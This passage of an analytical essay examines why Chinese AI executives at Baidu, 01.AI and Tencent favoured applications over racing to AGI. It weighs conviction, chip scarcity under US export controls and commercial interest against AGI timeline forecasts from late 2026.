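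Li then said, "I'm not even convinced that there is so-called AGI," meaning one model that suits every use and beats everyone at everything. When Campbell asked whether he was putting AGI to one side, Li answered, "I don't think about AGI a lot." He said Baidu trained models to solve the problems in its own applications.

In Paris, Li defined AGI as AI that is as smart as a person, but by the time he spoke to TIME, he defined it as AI that is better than anyone in every respect. Someone could easily doubt that AI will ever meet the later definition and still expect it to meet the earlier one. An AI that matched a competent professional in nearly every office job would transform Baidu's business even if specialists still beat it at some tasks.

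He argued that even someone as clever as Einstein can't solve a problem he has never heard of, and that Chinese factories are full of problems outsiders don't know about. This is a good reason to send engineers into factories but a weaker reason to doubt AGI, because a capable agent could read the maintenance records and ask the staff what goes wrong.

According to a Tencent Cloud press release (2026), Tong said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that people think of "one big super system and give it a term AGI", when there are "many different types of models that serve different purposes". He said customers wanted a choice, so Tencent Cloud offered tools that work with any model.

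If Li and Tong are right, the race to AGI has no definite end point that one company can reach first, and a company does better by fitting models to particular uses. The date of AGI then hardly matters. A single general model that did most jobs better than specialised ones would weaken their position, whenever it arrived.

Tong's colleague Yao described something close to that in June 2026, when he told Tong on stage that pretraining and post-training had become "a universal hammer that can strike any nail". The method behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, worked only for Go and similar games. Yao said a team that wants a strong coding agent also needs data on conversation, search and reasoning, because what a model learns from one task helps it with others. Tencent had seen this itself, since the chat and search skills its model gained from Yuanbao could carry over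 to WorkBuddy. Customers may still want both cheap models and strong ones, but if Yao is right, they have less reason to want a separate kind of model for each purpose.

### Something for other companies to build

Lee expected AGI fairly soon. *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) reported from a conference on 7 December 2024 that he thought it might take seven years, which would mean late 2031. In the accompanying transcript, Lee cited a slightly earlier date from Epoch AI, which he said had measured the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that another improvement of the same size, to GPT-6 or GPT-7, would reach AGI around 2030. "I believe this prediction is quite reliable," he said, though he also thought AI might not be able to do everything people can.

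About a week later, 01.AI laid off its pretraining team. On Lee's assumptions, GPT-6 would cost $10 billion, about 700 times 01.AI's revenue for 2024, so he could believe that AGI was six years away and still be quite sure that his company wouldn't build it.

At a May 2024 press briefing, Huang Wenhao of 01.AI said that the company's mission was to pursue AGI and make it accessible and beneficial to everyone, and that it would therefore keep building larger models. But by December, Kai-Fu Lee was saying that his researchers had to avoid "overly ambitious AGI experiments". In a column for WIRED's issue on the trends of 2025, republished as *李开复:在AGI进阶之路上,轻量化模型是解锁未来创新的关键*, he complained that OpenAI, Google and xAI were in an arms race for AGI and that their huge models were too expensive to run.

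Speaking to 宋思杭 in June 2026, Lee treated the decision as a business question of how much money a company would have to raise to come first and how likely it was to succeed. If the attempt cost $10 billion and had a 1% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth $1 trillion to break even, and a start-up would still have to find the $10 billion. This reasoning would still hold if AGI arrived early, and might even be stronger, because a small company would have less time to raise money and catch up. But Lee's plan depends on the winner selling or publishing what it has built.

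In November 2026 Lee applied the point to his whole industry, telling Fortune that Chinese companies were "born to make money" and "It's not so much to win AGI or win the race" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). This describes 01.AI well, but not its suppliers DeepSeek and Zhipu. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that his company was focused on achieving AGI, according to DW. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, regards AI that improves its own development as a critical path to AGI (Levi Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). 01.AI fine-tunes models from both companies, so it can avoid pursuing AGI itself partly because they are pursuing it.

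### Patience at Tencent

Yao wants AGI and thinks there is time to build it properly. He and Tong spoke at a Tencent conference in Beijing on 5 June 2026. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) has a full transcript, translated with Google's Gemini. The podcast's publisher had recently consulted for Tencent.

Tong asked whether Tencent was really as slow as people said. Yao replied that this depended on whether AI is a short game or a long one, and on whether one winner would take everything. He said people in Silicon Valley were afraid that everyone would be unemployed within a year or two and wanted to make money quickly and retire, but "our judgment is that AI is a long-term game". He compared 2026 to the 1970s, when the personal computer was new. He also expected the field to become more varied, with much still to do in robotics and in models that handle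 images and sound.

He also said that what mattered most was "establishing a long-term, AGI-based organization in China". The transcript suggests that he had Tencent in mind, although Zheng and Liao reported the remark as a statement that China needs an organisation dedicated to AGI, which sounds like a proposal for a national institute. He went on to say that the organisation should balance solid foundations, good products and exploratory research, that China did too little exploratory research, and that he hoped to bring more of it "into our organization".

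This seems to conflict with Tong's remark at Davos five months earlier, unless the two men mean different things by AGI. Tong didn't object on stage, and he called AI a marathon.

Yao's patience has shaped his team's work. Before Tencent's own pretraining was ready, he sent his best post-training engineers to improve Yuanbao, because he thought its users would matter for developing later models. Many of his engineers didn't understand why. Over five years, this could be an excellent use of those engineers, but it would look like a mistake if a rival reached AGI within 18 months and stayed ahead. An early AGI would weaken Yao's reason for putting applications first more than Lee's, although Tencent might still do well if Yao is right that the market will be varied. Tencent had stopped talking as if it had decades by November, when its executives told staff that AI could grow exponentially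 within a short time.

### How far off AGI looked in late 2026

The AGI-distance claim has two halves, distance and vagueness, and events in the autumn of 2026 were hard on the first.

In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Theorists had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a refutation, and Anthropic's, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras recounted that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

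Li's remark that the best models were far from human intelligence is out of date in mathematics. But mathematical problems are stated exactly and a computer can check the answers, which is true of few jobs in a company. According to Yicai Global, Li still said in November 2026 that the most urgent task was to find uses for AI that raise profits.

In its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This estimate, too, covers well-specified tasks.

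Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much earlier dates than the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Li, May 2024 | AI as smart as a person | After May 2034 |
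| Lee, December 2024 | AGI, citing Epoch AI | Around 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

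Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. AI could replace the best AI researchers in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer in 2035, and the polled experts' milestone requires it to outperform people in every such occupation. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because the AI Futures Project's broader milestone requires AI to beat top experts, who are better than 90th-percentile professionals, and is still forecast to come decades sooner. The poll's timing may explain some of the rest, since the experts answered before the autumn's proofs and METR's report.

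Li's estimate was right, and perhaps even too early, by the experts' median, but off by at least six years by the AI Futures Project's reckoning. Nobody can settle this yet, but the claim that AGI is far off requires the chance of an early AGI to be small enough to ignore, as well as a late median. Even if the AI Futures Project's lower figure is four times too high, the chance of AGI before 2028 is still about 9%. Tencent expects its heavy investment in infrastructure to start paying off in 2028, so a company planning on that scale can't reasonably leave AGI out of its plans.

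All four executives have also acknowledged that AI surprised them. Li told TIME that a year earlier he couldn't have imagined how powerful AI would look. In July 2022, when Yao first got a language model to answer a question by looking things up on Wikipedia, he expected the technique to change things in five or ten years, but it took less time. Tong agreed with him that technology often outpaces expectations. In an interview shown on 2 December 2026, Lee said his 2019 forecast that AI could displace 40% of jobs within 15 years had been too low, because language models and agents came "faster than my prediction" (Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*). If all the errors run in the same direction, that is some reason to make one's own forecasts earlier.

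The complaint that "AGI" is vague has held up better. The forecasts in the table describe at least three different achievements, and a manager who read only that "AGI" was coming in 2027 wouldn't know which one to prepare for. She could plan around narrower questions, such as when an agent can do a software tester's job for less than the tester's wage.

### If a small lead grows

AGI arriving early would not by itself force Baidu or 01.AI to race to build their own. They could use another developer's, as long as good models kept reaching them within a few months. The danger is that AI systems doing AI research could turn a small lead into a large one.

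A follower can fall further behind in capability even if its lag in months stays the same. If the leader's progress doubles in speed and the follower stays four months behind, those four months contain as much progress as eight months used to. This may already be happening to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December 2026 it was only about three months behind the best closed models, but it trailed them by many more points than it had at its October launch.

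The lag can also grow if the leader keeps its best research tools to itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that two laboratories each make one unit of progress a month and the leader is four units ahead. The leader then builds an AI researcher that doubles the leader's speed, and doesn't share it. After a year the leader is 16 units ahead, and the follower would need 16 months to reach the leader's current level. The usual measure of the gap, which looks back to when the leader was at the follower's present level, would understate the lag as eight months.

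Lee said in an interview with EO that a company has to keep its methods absolutely secret if it believes the first to reach AGI will take everything. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. The Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm was internal, so a comparison of models on sale would not have included it.

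In that world, the free models would be far behind the best ones. Lee's reason for leaving AGI to others and Yao's reason for patience would no longer hold, and the four executives' companies would be building products on much weaker models.

### Why the gap might stay small

The evidence from 2026 so far is against this. If the leaders' advantage had been compounding in the models they sold, the gap should have widened. By Yap's figures, the best Chinese models narrowed it from seven months to four between January and October. METR thinks Anthropic was moving unusually fast in that period, so the Chinese laboratories must have sped up as well. Lee gave a larger estimate of the gap in November, putting Chinese open-weight models six to 12 months behind the big American companies.

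In the interview with EO he also explained why followers catch up. He compared developing AI to landing on the Moon, where the first landing is the hardest because once others know it is possible, they can do it without knowing the details. They can study how a finished model behaves, train their own models on its answers (distillation), or find another route to the same result. He put the average gap between American and Chinese models at about six months, though it had been as short as three when DeepSeek released its model and might have grown to 12 since.

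Companies behind in the race can also use AI in their own research. Tong said in June that AI was writing the vast majority of Tencent's code. Discoveries also rarely stay with one laboratory for long, at least among the leaders. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same hypothesis in the same month.

These are good reasons to expect that any model on sale will soon have a cheaper imitation. They are weaker for a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use, because nobody outside can question it or train on its answers. But a laboratory that did this for a year would give up the income from its best product while still paying for its computing. The American companies need enormous sums from investors, as Lee pointed out, and having paying customers is one of the best ways to persuade those investors.

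A widening gap would also hurt some companies more than others. Baidu sells mostly in China, where its rivals have the same Chinese models to choose from and customers can't officially buy the leading American ones. 01.AI does about half its business abroad, where it may compete with companies that use the world's best models. Even so, 01.AI would gain nothing by racing, because it has almost no chance of pulling ahead. The prospect of a widening gap gives Tencent, which can afford to try, a stronger reason to race. The same is true of a government that doesn't want the whole country to depend on models a year out of date.

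## Conviction, scarcity or commercial interest

Robin Li, Kai-Fu Lee and Pony Ma may have put applications first because they believed in them, because they lacked the chips or money to race, or because applications were what their firms had to sell. Any of these motives could have produced the same speeches. It is more useful to look at what each man and his firm did when their circumstances changed:

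- If he spoke from conviction, he would hold to his position after chips and money became available.
- If he spoke from scarcity, his firm would spend more on models as soon as supply allowed.
- If he spoke from commercial interest, he would praise whichever part of the industry his firm was strong in, and change his tune when the firm's strengths changed.

The motives can also mix. An executive who can't buy chips may turn to applications out of necessity, come to believe in them, and build a business that depends on them.

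### How the chip restrictions worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. BIS tightened the rules a year later, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Sellers could still apply for a licence, but officials would refuse it by default.

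In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they generally needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that others owned. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts in March 2026 that Tencent preferred to buy chips because suppliers add a margin when they rent them out, but that regulations and short supply sometimes forced it to rent.

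In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to show that the exports won't delay American customers' orders, and requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips. Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

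For part of 2026, China's own policy was also a cause of the shortage. By May, American officials had approved some chip sales to buyers including Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. But the Chinese government was holding back purchases, partly to protect the country's own chip makers. It waited until July to tell leading AI companies that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, provided they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to temporarily relieve a training bottleneck without giving up on self-sufficiency.

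By mid-August, Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That is about five times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used to train V3, and the top of the range Lee thought a start-up would need for huge models. It was still a small purchase for Tencent. Even at $50,000 each, which is probably too high, 10,000 chips would have cost $500 million, or about 4% of the company's capital expenditure that quarter.

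On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by renting remote access to American chips in other countries' data centres, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). Sellers also need new licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

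Because of this rule, Lau warned two days later that Tencent's next model might be late. He said limits on supply were an obstacle for every Chinese company but expected Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

The restrictions hurt training more than inference. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so weak chips or slow connections hold up the whole run. Answering a request with a finished model takes far fewer chips, and a company can handle more requests by adding chips. Lau said Chinese chips could fully support Tencent's inference. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said those chips already ran the small model Hy4 flash efficiently and produced far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier, according to Yicai Global.

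A company limited to Chinese chips has a reason to favour applications even if its managers would rather build the country's largest model. This reason was probably weaker in 2025, when Chinese chips ran models less efficiently.

### Tencent bought chips when it could

Tencent tripled its capital expenditure in 2024, from $3.4 billion to $10.7 billion, which was 12% of revenue, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates* (2025). Going by growth rates Tencent gave later, nearly half of the 2024 spending came in the last three months of the year, just after Dowson Tong said company heads had too little patience with AI.

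Mo and Kim (2026) reported for Reuters that the shortage of advanced chips then limited Tencent's 2025 spending to about 79 billion yuan ($11.5 billion). That was 10.5% of revenue. If the "low teens" percentage in Tencent's plan meant 13%, the company had planned to spend about 98 billion yuan, and the shortage reduced that by roughly 19 billion.

Tencent had the money to invest more. In 2025 it spent HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) buying back its own shares, nearly as much as its capital expenditure. According to 凤凰AI研究院, Lau said in March 2026 that buybacks had been high because the company couldn't buy chips, and that it would reduce buybacks and invest more if supply improved. Tencent then did both in 2026, as would be expected if a chip shortage had been limiting its investment.

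The shortage also affected Tencent's customers. On the March call, Lau said the cloud business had lost revenue in 2025 because Tencent kept scarce processors for its own teams. Mitchell said more computing power was coming from rented capacity, Chinese chips, and advanced imported chips, which were "becoming available again".

But scarcity can't explain the whole change. Tencent originally planned to spend perhaps 98 billion yuan in 2025, which gives some idea of what it wanted to spend before the shortage interfered. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent 166 billion. Even if equipment had become 50% more expensive, that would be 111 billion at the old prices, more than the plan for all of 2025. Tencent's managers evidently wanted much more computing than they had wanted a year earlier, though they may have set the 2025 plan low because they already expected trouble buying chips.

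Much of what Tencent changed in its AI work also had little to do with imported chips. Export rules did not stop it from rebuilding the Hunyuan team or improving its data in 2024. Mitchell said AI talent had been scarce too, but he attributed Tencent's success in hiring to plenty of computing and to better pay and team culture, which Tencent could always have improved.

BIS's new policy on the H200 took effect on 15 January 2026, 11 days before Ma told staff that Tencent had been slow. Either event could account for the jump in spending that followed, so the dates don't show how much of the rise came from supply and how much from a change of mind.

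Lau gave another account of the earlier years. He said that when generative AI appeared, Tencent chose to use it first to strengthen its existing businesses, so that it could better afford new products later. This sounds like conviction, and it fits Tencent's conduct in 2023 and 2024 well, since the company put AI into advertising and games long before it had a popular chatbot. But he said this in 2026, when investors were asking why Tencent was behind, so he had a reason to present the delay as deliberate.

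Once Tencent's managers could buy more chips, they stopped believing that a company could safely wait. They still believed that AI makes money through products, and they put much of the new spending into products such as WorkBuddy and the WeChat assistant Xiaowei. Tencent's record is therefore evidence against conviction as the reason for waiting, but not as the reason for focusing on applications.

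### What Tencent had to gain

Tencent's managers also had commercial reasons to favour applications, which they stated openly. When an analyst asked in March 2026 which layers of the industry were most critical, Lau said the market was moving too fast to tell and Tencent would invest in all of them. But he said the application layer was "playing into our strength", because Tencent was good at designing products, connecting services and working across phones and computers.

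Mitchell explained why a cloud company profits from selling closer to the user. It earns a low price and a low margin from renting out bare processors, more from using them to produce tokens, and the most from building the computing into a software service.

Lau's view of AGI also suits Tencent. He said people had once thought that a single AGI model would rule over everybody, but that several companies now had strong models, each good at different things. If that continues, a company with popular products can do very well without the best model. Lau may believe this and also benefit from saying it. Tencent may be good at applications because its managers have believed in them for years, in which case they would act the same way whether out of conviction or commercial interest.

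Tencent's executives also say different things to different audiences. On the March call, Lau listed six things that protect a business from AI, including users who come to meet other people, licences that are hard to get and private data. He concluded that each of Tencent's major businesses was highly resilient. That November, the executives told staff that embracing AI was a matter of survival. The investors were worried about profits, while the employees needed a reason to change how they worked, so neither statement is good evidence of what the executives privately believed.

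Lau gave another reason for caution that none of the three explanations covers. He said that a company in China, unlike one in the United States, could not count on consumers to pay for subscriptions or on businesses to pay a lot for coding agents. A firm might hold back for that reason even if it had all the chips it wanted and no doubts about large models. But Tencent raised its spending sharply in the first quarter of 2026, when WorkBuddy had only just launched, so paying customers can't have caused the increase.

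### 01.AI was short of money

01.AI had much less money, and Chinese AI start-ups raised about a tenth as much venture funding as American ones. In 2024, while Lee was deciding what to do, venture funding for AI in China fell 20% from the previous year, according to KrASIA's *Baidu bets on practical AI as industry shifts to real-world applications*. Training giant models would have cost 01.AI many times its revenue.

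Chips were a problem too, though a less direct one. 01.AI rented its processors from cloud providers, so it depended on what they could spare. If its suppliers put their own teams first, as Tencent did in 2025, Lee might have struggled to rent enough chips even with more money. This may help explain his agreement with Alibaba, which could give the researchers computing power that 01.AI could not.

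Lee's public statements are unreliable evidence of his reasons. In October 2024 he said that chips and financing would not be a problem, but he later said that he had already decided by then to keep 01.AI to smaller models. He may have made the October statement to reassure customers, investors or staff.

By March 2025, when 01.AI was selling a platform built on DeepSeek's models, Kai-Fu Lee was calling foundation models a commodity. If commercial interest shaped his views, we would expect this kind of change. But DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 in the meantime, and seeing a strong model given away might have changed anyone's mind about what a model is worth.

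Lee's conviction has not been properly tested, because 01.AI has not announced enough new funding to resume training giant models. Lee estimates that this training would cost roughly 1.4 to 2.1 billion yuan a year, which is more than the money from the Hangzhou investors would cover.

01.AI's planned Hong Kong listing could provide a better test. If the company raised 5 billion yuan and Lee still relied on other companies' models, lack of money would no longer explain that choice. It would still be hard to tell conviction from commercial interest, because by then he would have a profitable, or at least growing, software business and little reason to risk it on training models.

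There is therefore good evidence that scarcity drove Lee's decision at the end of 2024, but it is much less clear why he has stuck to it.

### Baidu could have spent more on models

Scarcity fits Baidu worst. It had plenty of cash, made its own AI chips, and was among the companies American officials allowed to buy foreign ones. Its chip rental business was also growing fast, and some customers used the chips to train their own models. If Baidu had been desperate for computing power to improve Ernie, it would probably have kept more of it for itself.

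This isn't conclusive, because a chip that Baidu can rent out may not be good enough to train a leading model. Baidu does not publish how it divides its computing capacity between Ernie and its customers. A shortage of the best chips may have slowed Ernie, but Baidu still had money and computing capacity that it chose to use elsewhere.

At first, Li's praise for applications matched Baidu's strengths. KrASIA's preview of 2025 reports that the document library Wenku had more than 40 million paying users, up 60% from a year earlier, and that Baidu had won 40 contracts for large-model projects in 2024. Li predicted at the time that 2025 would be a pivotal year for AI applications.

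Li kept praising applications after they stopped doing so well for Baidu. By the third quarter of 2026, the company's application revenue was flat and its cloud revenue was growing fast. If Li only praised whatever Baidu was best at selling, he would have started saying that the value lay in infrastructure. Instead, he admitted that selling tokens earned more for the time being, but still said that applications would win in the end. This is the best evidence of conviction for any of the three firms.

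Commercial interest could explain Li's praise of applications whether Baidu's own sell well or badly, because his cloud business benefits from the computing and tokens used by every application that customers build on it. But this means that nothing he says in favour of applications could count as evidence against the explanation.

Li's views on models have changed, and each position suited Baidu at the time. In 2023, when Ernie was by his account China's most used model, he wanted there to be only a few. In 2024, when Baidu was selling access to a closed model, he dismissed open ones. In 2026, the year Baidu opened a marketplace for other companies' models, he said that successful AI products did not depend on any single model. He also had new evidence each time, especially after DeepSeek's success, so the pattern doesn't prove that he was insincere. But it does suggest that his statements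 about models deserve less weight than his statements about applications.

### A borderline case and the official line

Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan faced much the same choice as Lee when he left the race to build general models and turned to medical AI. His interest in medicine predates DeepSeek's R1, which made general models so hard for a small company to sell. Conviction is therefore a somewhat more plausible motive for Wang than for Lee, who was still arguing in November 2024 that 01.AI had to build its own models.

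But Wang is a borderline member of this group, because choosing a field for his own company is not the same as arguing that other companies should put applications before models. Scarcity could also explain his choice, since Baichuan, too, lacked a large, profitable business to pay for training.

The Chinese government's "AI Plus" policy also favours the use of AI across industry, so executives who praise applications in public may sometimes be following official wording. Li asked the government for policies to promote AI applications as early as November 2023, and doing so served Baidu's interests whether or not he believed in it.
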